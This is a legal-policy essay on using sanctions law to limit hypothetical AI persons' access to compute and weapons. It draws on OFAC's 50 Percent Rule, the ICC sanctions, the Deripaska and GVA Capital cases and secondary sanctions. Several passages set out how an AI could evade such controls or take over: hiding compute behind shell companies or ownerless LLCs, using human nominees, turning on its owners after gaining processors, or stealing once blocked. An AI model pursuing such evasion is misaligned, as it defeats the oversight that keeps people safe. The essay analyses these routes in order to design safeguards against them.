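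The ban on AI persons would allow all three purchases if the servers kept the AI person within its limit. If the limit were 1,000 processors and the AI person already had 900, the seller could deliver all eight servers. If it had 950, the seller could deliver only six, because a seventh would bring the total to 1,006. The AI person would keep the money it had meant to spend on the other two.

### Over-compliance and the ICC

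Narrow sanctions stay narrow only if firms keep doing the business that remains lawful, and many do not. Over-compliance means refusing lawful business with a sanctioned or suspect person to avoid risk, and it can make sense for each firm. Suppose a landlord expects $3,000 in profit from a lease and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that OFAC will fine it $377,700. The expected fine is $3,777, so the landlord does better by turning the tenant away, even though a fine is unlikely.

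The sanctions on the ICC are unusually well documented because the targets are judges who can describe what happened to them. President Trump signed the order imposing them in February 2025, after the court investigated American personnel in Afghanistan and issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The United States and Israel are not members of the court, and the order describes the court's actions as baseless. The sanctions began with Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor, and now cover 13 current and former court officials, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*.

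Khan lost his bank accounts, and Microsoft cancelled his ICC email address, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. Microsoft has said it never suspended services to the court itself. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge listed in August 2025, immediately lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* reports that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed the accounts of the French judge Nicolas Guillou, and that his bookings through Expedia were cancelled at once. Three listed judges say in a lawsuit that they have also lost banking services and health insurance, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative, an advocacy group that supports the suit.

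Much of this is ordinary compliance, since Amazon and PayPal are American companies and the law forbids them to serve a blocked person. But some firms seem to have cut off Prost and Guillou at once when they could have taken about a month. OFAC gave Americans until 19 September 2025 to wind down their dealings with them, according to RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 9* (2025).

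The clearer cases of over-compliance are outside the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks and companies with no legal duty to obey OFAC may still refuse a listed person because they fear losing access to the American banking system. The sanctions have also harmed people who were never listed. The director of the ICC's Trust Fund for Victims said that a project to give victims medical care was more than a year late because a partner organisation had pulled out over the sanctions. The United States did not list the court itself until October 2026, so the partner probably left while it was still lawful to work with the fund.

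The United States listed the whole court on 9 October 2026, but the listing has not yet taken full effect. A general licence allows most dealings with the court until 7 April 2027, and others cover software, pensions and the detention of nine prisoners, according to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). None of them covers the judges and officials whom the United States has listed individually. The court's member states began their annual meeting on 30 November, and Reuters reported in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) that they were unlikely to agree on reforms to satisfy Washington. The judges' lawsuit, filed in June, was still pending when the United States listed the court, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

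The court has replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software and paid its staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance. Its most pressing problem is finding a bank. Infokava reports that diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money, and hope for a solution by mid-February.

AI persons might respond in the same way. If they expected American firms to drop them, they would have reason to buy from suppliers that the United States cannot reach. A regulator would have more trouble counting those processors. Over-compliance could therefore weaken the ban as well as harm AI persons that obey it.

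A statute could reduce the problem by stating that landlords, lawyers and others outside the two markets face no liability for serving an AI person. It could also protect a compute seller that checked the register and found room under the limit, even if the register was wrong. Sellers would then have less reason to look into a suspicious order that passed the check, but this still seems better than strict liability, which gives every cloud provider a reason to refuse AI persons altogether.

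### The incentive objection

The main objection to blocking AI persons as a class goes like this:

1. AI rights promote safety only if AIs gain from lawful trade.
2. Blocking ends lawful trade.
3. So blocking the whole class defeats the purpose of granting the rights.

Salib and Goldstein, who proposed the link between safety and trade, doubt that giving AIs only protective rights, such as a right not to be switched off arbitrarily, would keep the peace. Humans would lose roughly as much from such a right as the AI would gain, so they would be tempted to take it back as AIs became more capable, and the AIs would expect them to. Trade is more stable because both sides would lose by ending it.

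The premise about trade is slightly too strong, because war also destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it should prefer any peace that gives it more, even without trade. But a blocked AI person cannot use anything it owns, so it would gain almost nothing from peace. The objection therefore still holds, at least for AIs with a reasonable chance of winning.

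Whether blocking ends lawful trade depends on the licences OFAC issues. OFAC could block every AI person and then issue a general licence for everything except weapons and large amounts of compute. On paper, this would be the same as banning AI persons from those two markets, but any kind of business the licence did not mention would remain illegal until OFAC licensed it. OFAC could also withdraw the licence much more easily than Congress could repeal a statute. The State Department has said that the ICC's 180-day licence "can be adjusted" depending on how talks with the member states go. An AI person whose right to trade was reviewed every 180 days would have little reason to count on a long peace.

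The objection therefore seems right about blocking as a general rule. The natural reply is to apply the market-specific ban to every AI person and reserve blocking as a penalty for those that break it. Salib and Goldstein warn that overly harsh penalties could make useful trade impossible, so minor breaches should carry light penalties. An AI person that filed a late compute log might pay a fine. One that went over its limit might lose the right to buy more processors for five years, much as under a denial order. OFAC or a similar agency would block an AI person only for a serious breach, such as trying to buy missiles.

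Blocking works much better as a penalty than as a general rule because the owner keeps title to the property, so the state can later restore access. An AI person with $10 million in a blocked account has a reason to cooperate if it can regain access, for instance by handing over what it bought and accepting inspections. If the state had blocked the account merely because its owner was an AI person, nothing the owner did would release the money.

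An AI person planning a breach could weaken the penalty by first moving its money out of reach. OFAC can already block property during an investigation, but that would help only if somebody had noticed the plan. A blocked AI person that kept running would have no lawful income and might steal, as North Korea has done. The threat also works only if AI persons that obey the ban can trust that they will not be blocked. If a government blocked some of them for political reasons, the others would learn that obedience did not protect them.

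### Compute as subsistence

Compute is the hardest case for this reply, because an AI person needs it to run and could also become dangerous with it. An AI person that cannot buy or rent any processors stops working, whatever else the law allows it to buy.

OFAC deals with a similar problem when it blocks human beings, who still need food and medicine. Its General License No. 6 allows Americans to supply blocked individuals with food, medicine and medical devices in quantities consistent with personal, non-commercial use. Regulators could give AI persons an equivalent allowance of compute. But a person can eat only so much, and buying extra food doesn't make anyone dangerous. An AI person has no comparable limit on how much compute it can use, and could use extra processors to think faster, run more copies of itself or train a more capable successor.

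If the translating AI person can run on one server, it might use the other seven to translate more, which is growth its rights are meant to encourage, or to train a stronger version of itself. A limit on the number of processors it holds also does not limit its total computing over time. Its 64 processors would provide 560,640 processor-hours in a year, as much as 1,000 processors would provide in about 23 days. A small allowance therefore mostly slows a patient AI person down. The delay may still be very valuable, since it gives people longer to notice what the AI person is doing. But the register should probably record hours of use as well as processor counts where possible.

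Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips will keep paying people, which gives some support for a compute limit that is tight but well above zero. An AI short of energy will instead see people as competitors, because people need energy to live. A compute limit makes it more likely that AI persons will run short of chips rather than energy, but it would not guarantee this, because many AI persons within their limits could together still use a great deal of electricity.

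The limit would also have to change as software improves, because the same 1,000 processors could do more, and a limit that is safe one year may be too high a few years later. Lowering it would protect people, but to AI persons it would look like the start of a broken promise. A statute could set out in advance how regulators would revise the limit and the most they could lower it in any year, so that AI persons could plan for the cuts.

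The same dependence on compute makes blocking a much harsher penalty for an AI person than for a human. A blocked judge can still buy bread from a neighbour with cash, but a blocked AI person that rents its servers will stop running when it cannot pay the next bill. Blocking therefore brings back the threat of being switched off, which the AI person's rights were supposed to remove. Once it stops running, it also cannot answer the accusations against it.

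An agency could avoid this by issuing a specific licence along with the block. The licence would let one named provider draw enough from the blocked account to run one copy of the AI person under supervision. The plan could still fail if providers over-complied and all refused the business, even though it was licensed. American sanctions on Iran have long exempted medicine, yet many foreign banks have refused to handle payments for it. The government might therefore have to run the server itself.

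If an AI person were too dangerous to run at all, the state could store its weights and memories and keep it switched off until a court had heard the case, with a human lawyer representing it. This would be less final than deletion, because the court could order it switched back on.

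## Ownership and control under the 50 Percent Rule

A ban on selling compute to AI persons would achieve little if an AI person could buy a company and have it order the processors. OFAC has the same problem with people on the SDN List, who can set up companies faster than OFAC can list them. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule therefore blocks any entity at least half owned by blocked persons, even if the entity itself is not listed.

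### The arithmetic

Under OFAC's first version of the rule, from February 2008, a company was blocked if a single blocked person owned at least 50 percent of it. OFAC did not combine the stakes of different owners, according to Pillsbury's *OFAC Makes Important Update to Ownership Control Guidance*, so a company was not blocked under the rule if two blocked persons each owned 49 percent of it.

OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* of 13 August 2014 closed this gap by adding blocked persons' stakes together. If X and Y are both blocked and each owns 25 percent of a company, their stakes total 50 percent and the company is blocked, even if X and Y have never met. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* explains that stakes are added across sanctions programmes, so a blocked Russian banker's shares and a blocked drug trafficker's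 shares count towards the same total.

Suppose X, a blocked person, owns 49 percent of a shipping company, appoints every director and decides where the ships go, while a passive investor who is not blocked owns the other 51 percent. The company is not blocked, because blocked persons own less than 50 percent of it. OFAC still advises caution with such companies, because it may list them later and because a deal with the company may really be a deal with X. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014) adds that Americans may trade with the company but may not negotiate or sign a contract with X, even when he is acting only as its chief executive, so someone else must act for the company.

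When companies own other companies, the rule applies at each level of ownership. If blocked persons own at least 50 percent of a company, that company is blocked and everything it owns counts in full at the next level. If they own less than 50 percent, none of its holdings count. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers compare this to a "light switch". If a blocked person X owns half of A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, all three companies are blocked, although X's economic share of C is only 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If X owns 49 percent of A and A owns all of C, neither company is blocked, although X's share of C is 49 percent.

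Cleary Gottlieb gives a more complicated example. Two blocked persons each own 25 percent of company A, and one of them also owns 45 percent of company B, which he controls. Company C has three shareholders: A with 20 percent, B with 60 percent, and the man who controls B with 20 percent. A is blocked because blocked persons own 50 percent of it, but B is not, because they own only 45 percent. Only A's stake and the man's direct stake therefore count toward the blocked total for C, which is 40 percent, so C is not blocked. But the two blocked persons indirectly own 10 percent of C through A and 27 percent through B, which with the 20 percent held directly makes 57 percent, and one of them controls C's majority shareholder.

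OFAC tolerates such results because percentages are easy to check. A bank can apply the rule from a list of shareholders without judging who controls whom. Firms still make mistakes. *Old Rule, New Risk* (Torres, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid OFAC a penalty in 2023 after its screening missed customers that were not on the SDN List but were owned by people who were.

### Deripaska's stake in En+

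Control never triggers the 50 Percent Rule, but it can justify listing a company by name. On 6 April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska, his holding company En+, and Rusal, then the largest aluminium producer outside China. Deripaska owned about 70 percent of En+, enough to block it automatically. En+ owned only about 48 percent of Rusal, too little for the rule to apply, so OFAC listed Rusal by name as a company that En+ owned or controlled. Aluminium prices rose by about 30 percent in two weeks, and OFAC soon issued licences that let customers keep dealing with Rusal while the company negotiated.

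Under the deal that the Treasury sent to Congress in December 2018, Deripaska cut his stake in En+ to 44.95 percent. He could vote only 35 percent, with independent trustees voting the rest, and independent directors took eight of the 12 seats on the board. He got no cash for the shares he gave up. En+ raised its stake in Rusal to about 57 percent, but those shares no longer counted toward Deripaska's ownership of Rusal under the 50 Percent Rule, because he now owned less than half of En+.

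Many members of Congress thought the deal was too lenient on Deripaska. The House voted 362 to 53 against it, and 57 senators opposed it, three short of the number they needed to proceed. OFAC delisted both companies on 27 January 2019. A few days earlier, The New York Times had reported that Deripaska and holders close to him, including relatives and his charitable foundation, would together still own a majority of En+. Relatives' shares don't count under the 50 Percent Rule unless the relatives are blocked or are holding the shares for him. But the deal went further than the rule by giving independent parties the votes on many of those shares. The drop to 44.95 percent would have met the rule's ownership test by itself. The voting limits and the new board addressed control, which the test doesn't cover. Deripaska stayed on the SDN List, and a federal appeals court rejected his challenge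 in March 2022.

The addition rule nearly blocked En+ a second time. After the deal, the state bank VTB held about 21 percent of En+, and En+ bought that stake back in 2020. If VTB had still held it in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and OFAC blocked the bank, blocked persons would have owned about 66 percent of En+. The sanctions on VTB would then have immediately blocked En+ as well.

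### Kerimov's money

The case of GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, shows that staying under 50 percent on paper is not always enough to comply with sanctions. According to OFAC (2025), the firm's managers travelled to France at least twice in 2016 to interest Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, in an American technology company, and showed him its prototypes. He agreed to invest, and from then on the firm dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on the wishes of "the Investor". They settled on $20 million, which came from Prosperity, a partnership in Guernsey. A company in the British Virgin Islands owned Prosperity, and a Delaware trust called Heritage Trust owned both.

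OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018. A month later GVA received a legal opinion that Prosperity was not blocked, because nobody on the SDN List nominally owned half of it. The opinion also warned that no sale could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly. Over the next three years GVA moved the stake from Prosperity to its parent company, tried twice to sell it, consulting Gadzhiev both times, and prepared to distribute the shares. By April 2021 the $20 million investment was worth as much as $436 million.

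In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the most the law allowed. Of that, $214 million was for dealing with Kerimov's property. This was twice the combined value of the four transactions ($18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million), even though three were only attempted. The rest was for the firm's response to a subpoena. GVA had handed over about 173 documents and certified that it had finished, then found some 1,300 more two years later. The fine was OFAC's largest since its 2023 settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and GVA did not admit wrongdoing, as Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* notes.

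In June 2022, OFAC froze Heritage Trust, which held about $1.3 billion. Its legal theory is that Kerimov kept an interest in the trust, so the trust's property was blocked whatever the ownership papers said. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) describes a suit in which a plaintiff named Kerimova says OFAC "falsely claimed" that the trust was formed to hold and manage Kerimov's American assets. If the court agrees with her, OFAC's case on the trust will look much weaker, but GVA's managers would still have to explain why they kept consulting the nephew.

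In December 2025, OFAC settled two related cases, one with a Chicago private equity firm and one with a former fiduciary of a blocked person's family trust. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 2026) sets out the reasoning. A transfer is a sham if the blocked person gives up the property only on paper. One oligarch put his private jet in a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, another Russian billionaire, moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children, and OFAC stopped the foundations' money from passing through American banks before it had even listed them. Torres gives the simplest example, in which a man who owns 60 percent of a company "sells" 20 percent to a relative and declares himself a minority shareholder.

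Under the guidance, firms should look out for low prices, buyers who are relatives or who know nothing about the business, needlessly complicated structures, and transfers close to the date of a listing. Davis Polk, a New York law firm, objects that many of these have innocent explanations. Someone who has just been listed has good reason to make a genuine sale quickly, and rich people put money in trust for their children for reasons unrelated to sanctions. The guidance also gives no example of a firm investigating a warning sign and properly deciding to proceed. In Davis Polk's view, OFAC has replaced a bright-line rule with a judgement about all the circumstances without admitting it, and has punished people who relied on legal advice about the old rule.

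OFAC is surely right that a sale that exists only on paper should not unfreeze a jet. But Davis Polk's complaint about cost is serious for anyone who wants to copy the rule. The GVA case was easy because the managers had stayed at the sanctioned man's house. A supplier with 10,000 customers can use software to compare ownership percentages, but it can't investigate every customer's family.

### Tests that count control

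The European Union and the United Kingdom consider control as well as ownership. EU guidance treats a company as covered by an asset freeze if a listed person owns half of it or controls it, for instance through the power to appoint most of the board or to use the company's assets. The British regulations apply if a listed person holds more than half of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or could reasonably be expected to get their way in most cases, "by whatever means". British officials do not normally add up the stakes of unrelated listed people, however. The shipping company that X runs with a 49 percent stake is therefore frozen under the British rules but not the US rule. The company in which X and Y each own a quarter is blocked in the United States, but probably not in the United Kingdom.

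English judges have struggled with the phrase "by whatever means". In October 2023, in *Mints v National Bank Trust*, the Court of Appeal suggested that President Putin, who was on the British sanctions list, controlled a Russian state-owned bank. It accepted that on this reading he might control everything in Russia, though it did not need to settle the point to decide the case. A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge declined to treat a subsidiary of the private oil company Lukoil as controlled by Putin. The judge reasoned that the test concerns the influence a person already has over a company, and that being able to take control is not enough.

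A control test catches more evasion but gives sellers less certainty. The United States now seems to be moving towards one through enforcement. King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era* interprets the GVA case as a shift towards sanctions based on control, and Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* concludes that the rule is now only one of the checks OFAC expects.

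### AI persons as shareholders

The 50 Percent Rule would need rewriting before it could support a compute limit, because it was designed for people who are barred from buying anything. Suppose each AI person may hold 1,000 processors, and the law treats any company at least half owned by AI persons as another AI person. A single AI person could then form 100 companies and hold 100,000 processors through them. To prevent this, the law would have to count the companies' processors against the owner's limit.

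The 50 Percent Rule is all-or-nothing, which makes it a poor way to count processors. An AI person could own 49 percent of each of 100 companies, with human partners holding the rest, and if each company had 1,000 processors, none of the 100,000 would count toward the AI person's limit. Multiplying each company's processors by the AI person's ownership share would count 49,000. That method is better for a limit on quantity, but it fails when the AI person's ownership share doesn't reflect its control. If an AI person owned 10 percent of a company and ran it, only 100 of the company's 1,000 processors would count, even though the AI person directed all of them. A sensible rule would count an AI person's share of each company's processors, or all of them if it controls the company.

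Small stakes are harder to deal with. Suppose 50 AI persons each own 1 percent of a company with 40,000 processors. Each is counted as holding 400 processors, well within its limit of 1,000. This seems harmless if they are strangers who bought the shares as savings, but if they vote together, they have half the votes in a company with 40 times as many processors as any of them may hold.

OFAC would add the 50 stakes together, whereas the British authorities would check whether the shareholders were acting jointly. The British method is fairer for human shareholders, and investigators can look for meetings and messages. But AI persons that run on copies of the same model might vote the same way on everything without communicating, so there would be no agreement to find. That is a good reason to add their stakes together even without evidence of an agreement.

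Adding AI persons' holdings together causes a problem when the shares trade on an exchange. Their combined holding in a large company could pass 50 percent because a pension fund sold some shares, and a supplier that delivered processors the next day would have broken the law. The statute could avoid this by testing ownership on a fixed date each year and giving the company some months to adjust. Such a delay seems unnecessary for weapons, and a company could lose the right to buy them as soon as AI persons own half of it.

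A ban on all AI persons makes one form of evasion harder. Torres's 60 percent owner can sell to an unlisted relative because OFAC has listed him but not his family. Under a class-wide ban, an AI person would have to sell to a human, because any other AI person's shares would count toward the same total.

### AI managers

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is based only on ownership, so a company run by an AI that owns none of it would count as entirely human-owned. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies would create this arrangement.

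Under the British test, an AI would control a company if it could have the company run as it wishes. An owner who reads the logs, sometimes overrules the AI and could easily replace it controls the company herself, but if she has signed everything it sent her for a year, the AI probably does. Many firms will fall in between because they let software set prices and order stock but could in principle stop. A regulator who read the test's phrase "by whatever means" broadly would find AI control in all of them, much as the Court of Appeal found that Putin might control every business in Russia.

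The narrower reading from *Litasco* would spare those firms, but it fits AI less well than it fits oil companies. A capable AI might do what its owners want for three years and then take over in a week, after the processors had been delivered. It may therefore make sense to use the narrow test for most purchases and a stricter one for very large ones, where the seller would ask for a named human who can cancel the order and shut the system down. Regulators could also look at where the profits go, since share ownership matters little if the profits accumulate in an account that only the AI can draw on.

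OFAC's rule against dealing with a blocked chief executive suggests a simpler safeguard. The law could bar an AI person from placing large compute orders on anyone else's behalf, so that a human employee had to place them. A tired or careless employee would approve orders without checking them, but investigators could at least question her.

### Companies with no owners

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already lets software run a company that nobody owns. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are mostly up to them:

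1. A woman forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She puts money into the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

The program now directs the company, which still exists and still owns the money. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override some of these laws. Where it can't, two LLCs might own each other so that each has a member.

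Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this was possible and thought it alarming. He expected such companies to do best in crime, since nobody can imprison a program and it can move or copy itself to evade the police. He also doubted that legislators would stop them, because states compete for registration fees and a state that asked companies difficult questions would lose business to other states. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about both proposals, replied that courts would not accept Bayern's reading because it stretches statutes whose drafters plainly assumed that an LLC would have members.

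Scherer is probably right about the courts, since a judge who found an ownerless company buying missiles would look hard for a reason to dissolve it. But sellers decide whether to deal with the company before a court does, and a memberless LLC would pass the 50 Percent Rule because it has no owners, so the blocked total is zero. If two LLCs own each other, each counts as an AI company only if the other does, so the arithmetic is equally consistent with both being covered and with neither. OFAC starts from known blocked persons and works outwards, and since it would find none here, it would treat neither company as covered.

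| | **50 Percent Rule** | **British control test** |
|---|---|---|
| **50 AI persons own 1 percent each** | Covered | Covered only if they act together |
| **An AI runs a company that a human owns** | Not covered | Covered if the AI can usually get its way |
| **An AI runs a company that nobody owns** | Not covered | Covered if the AI can usually get its way |

Reversing the burden of proof would close the gap. Under the 50 Percent Rule, shares with no known blocked owner don't count toward the threshold. For large compute purchases, the law could instead presume that such shares belong to an AI person until the buyer traces more than half of its ownership to human beings. Most firms could do this in an afternoon, but a memberless LLC never could, because it has no owners to trace.

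### The Affiliates Rule

American export controls adopted the 50 percent test in September 2025, when BIS applied it to the Entity List. Until then, the controls covered a listed company's branch offices but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could avoid the controls by forming new foreign companies, and that BIS then had to publish a new rule for each batch. The Affiliates Rule, as BIS calls it, automatically covers any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

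BIS made exporters strictly liable and required them to find out who owns their customers. An exporter that knows a listed party has a stake in a customer, but can't establish how large it is, must find out, apply for a licence or show that an exception applies. Significant minority stakes and shared directors are warning signs that call for further checks. The rule has limits that would matter for AI persons. It does not reach American companies, even if a listed party owns them outright, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. BIS also left out people under denial orders, because it already has a procedure for extending those orders to related parties, with notice and a chance to respond. The 50 Percent Rule gives affiliates neither, although a company that thinks it poses no risk can ask BIS for an exclusion.

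The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it under a trade truce with China, agreed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November and provided for the rule to return automatically a year later. On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce (National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026)). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, continued the suspension through 10 January 2027.

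Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) observes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the second delay, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the rule's text has not changed. In late November, National Law Review still expected Washington to use the rule as leverage in negotiations, and thought it might suspend the rule again or bring it back on short notice. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule has applied throughout.

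The exchange may have benefited the United States, whose factories need rare earths, but it is awkward for BIS, which wrote in September 2025 that national security required the rule. Exporters have now had three starting dates in sixteen months. Some large companies are updating their contracts anyway, but a small exporter might understandably wait to see whether the January date holds.

A compute limit for AI persons would face more pressure than this, because the buyers themselves would have something to offer. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI trades a vaccine for compute. An AI person with a vaccine could instead ask the government for a higher limit, and a president who could grant one by publishing a notice would find it hard to refuse during an epidemic. Foreign governments might also ask for exemptions for their own AI persons in trade talks. If the limit were in a statute,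 Congress would have to vote to change it, which would not prevent such a deal but would slow it down and make it public. The statute should not include a power to suspend the limit. In November 2025, BIS could suspend its rule "for one year", which is much easier to defend than a repeal.

For computing power, BIS has gone beyond the 50 percent test. Under its November 2026 rule on access to foreign data centres, BIS considers where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered and expects data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

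### Ownership registers

All of these tests work only if the seller can find out who owns the customer, and in the United States it often can't. Delaware, where AI persons may first appear, does not ask for the owners' names when somebody forms an LLC.

Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. From January 2024, it required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it, so the Act, unlike the 50 Percent Rule, covered people in the position of X with his ships. In March 2025, after a year of lawsuits, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. That left only foreign companies registered to do business there, a tiny fraction of the original number. A federal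 appeals court upheld the Act that December, so the Treasury could presumably restore domestic reporting without a new act of Congress.

Even in its original form, the Act would have missed most of the cases above. It defines a beneficial owner as an "individual", which in ordinary legal usage means a human being, so a company owned by an AI person might have had nobody to report. Fifty shareholders with 1 percent each would have fallen far below the 25 percent threshold. The reports were also confidential. Police could see them, and banks could with the customer's consent, but a firm selling servers could not.

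Britain has had a free public register of people with significant control over companies since 2016. For years the registrar accepted entries without checking them, and it began to require proof of identity only in November 2025. Ownership registers in the EU were also public until 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that opening them to everyone interfered too much with owners' privacy.

The registry that would keep AI persons' compute totals could avoid much of that conflict by giving sellers less information. A company that wanted more than a modest number of processors would report its owners and managers to the registry, traced back to humans or registered AI persons, and refile when they changed. The registry would do the multiplication and count each AI person's share toward its total. When an order came in, the seller would enter the company's number and learn only whether the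 purchase was within the limits. The seller would not see the shareholders' names or have to judge who controlled whom.

Such a register would have to cover domestic companies, which FinCEN has just exempted and the Affiliates Rule leaves out. It would also depend on honest filings. A human who files as the owner of a company she is holding for an AI would pass every check described here, but prosecutors could charge her for signing a false statement to the government.

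## Secondary sanctions on third parties

A compute register can stop a server maker in Texas from selling an AI person too many processors, but a supplier in Dubai has no duty to consult it. Iran and Russia likewise buy much of what they need from countries that have not joined American sanctions. The United States tries to deter such trade with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign third parties for dealing with a sanctioned person even when the deal has no link to the United States.

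### Dollar payments and foreign deals

Primary sanctions apply to Americans and to conduct in the United States. They can also apply to a foreign bank, because most dollar payments between countries pass through New York. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Its staff had removed names from payment messages so that American banks would not notice. BNP agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The offence was using American banks. If BNP had handled the same clients' payments in euros through Paris, it would probably not have broken American law.

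A foreign company can also be liable for causing an American to break sanctions. A subsidiary of CSE Global, a Singapore engineering group, paid suppliers on Iranian projects in dollars from its account at a Singapore bank. American banks processed the payments without knowing they were for Iran. OFAC treated the company as having caused those banks to export services to Iran, and the company settled for $12 million in 2017.

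Secondary sanctions can apply even when a transaction involves no American bank. Kenyon's *Secondary Sanctions* explains that the United States cannot tell foreigners what to do at home in their own currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with them. A Turkish bank that handles a payment in lira for a Russian arms factory has broken no American law, so the Treasury cannot fine it, but the bank may lose its American business.

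### Correspondent accounts

The American business that matters to most banks is an account in New York. A bank that wants to send dollars abroad keeps a dollar account at a larger bank, known as its correspondent. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertiliser producer that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and wants to be paid in dollars. JPMorgan takes the money out of the Azerbaijani bank's account and pays Citibank through the Federal Reserve. Citibank then credits the Belarusian bank, which pays the producer. The payment depends on two American banks even though the fertiliser never enters the United States.

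Suppose the Azerbaijani bank also has a customer that supplies a blocked Russian arms factory. The threat works like this:

1. The Treasury warns foreign banks that those serving the factory's suppliers may lose their American accounts.
2. The Azerbaijani bank compares what it earns from the customer with what the account is worth.
3. It drops the customer, and perhaps other customers who trade with Russia, to be safe.
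4. If it keeps the customer and the Treasury finds out, OFAC can list the bank, and JPMorgan must close the account.

The bank should drop the customer if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is what the bank would lose if punished and *G* is its profit from the customer. If the profit is $2 million and losing access to dollars would cost the bank $400 million, it should drop the customer once the chance of punishment exceeds 0.5 percent. A border bank that earns $5 million from Russian trade and $1 million from dollar business should keep its Russian customers even if punishment is certain.

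In *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, Matvos and Neiman (2026) compared banks sanctioned between 2021 and 2025 with unsanctioned banks in the same countries. Among sanctioned banks that reported any correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before listing to 28 percent after, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 percent. Many listed banks could still make payments, but through longer chains that added cost and risk. Unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar also lost Western correspondents, probably because those correspondents were avoiding the whole country.

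The study is good evidence that the penalty harms banks. But it measures what happens after banks are listed, so it doesn't show how often the threat alone makes listing unnecessary.

### Executive Order 14114

The largest recent test of the threat of secondary sanctions began on 22 December 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14114. It let OFAC cut off or block foreign banks that carried out significant transactions for Russia's military industry, whether they acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). The law firm Dorsey notes that American banks would have ten days to close a listed bank's account. In June 2024 OFAC widened the threat to cover dealings with nearly everyone blocked under the main Russia order, including Russia's largest banks.

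Foreign banks reacted within weeks of the order. By mid-2024 Chinese banks were returning about 80 percent of yuan payments from Russia, according to Russian media cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*. Smaller banks without American business handled some of the payments, which took 18 days on average (bne IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix*). Banks in the United Arab Emirates refused payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian, according to OSW's *Russia's weak spot* (2024).

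Trade fell less than payments did, and in China's case the fall was short:

| | Change in exports to Russia from a year earlier | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Down nearly 16 percent in March 2024 and 13.5 percent in April | Back to the previous year's level within months, and 10 percent above it in August |
| **Turkey** | Down by a third in the first quarter and 28 percent in the first half | Still down almost 30 percent in June |
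| **UAE** | No comparable figure | Banks were still refusing some payments in late August |

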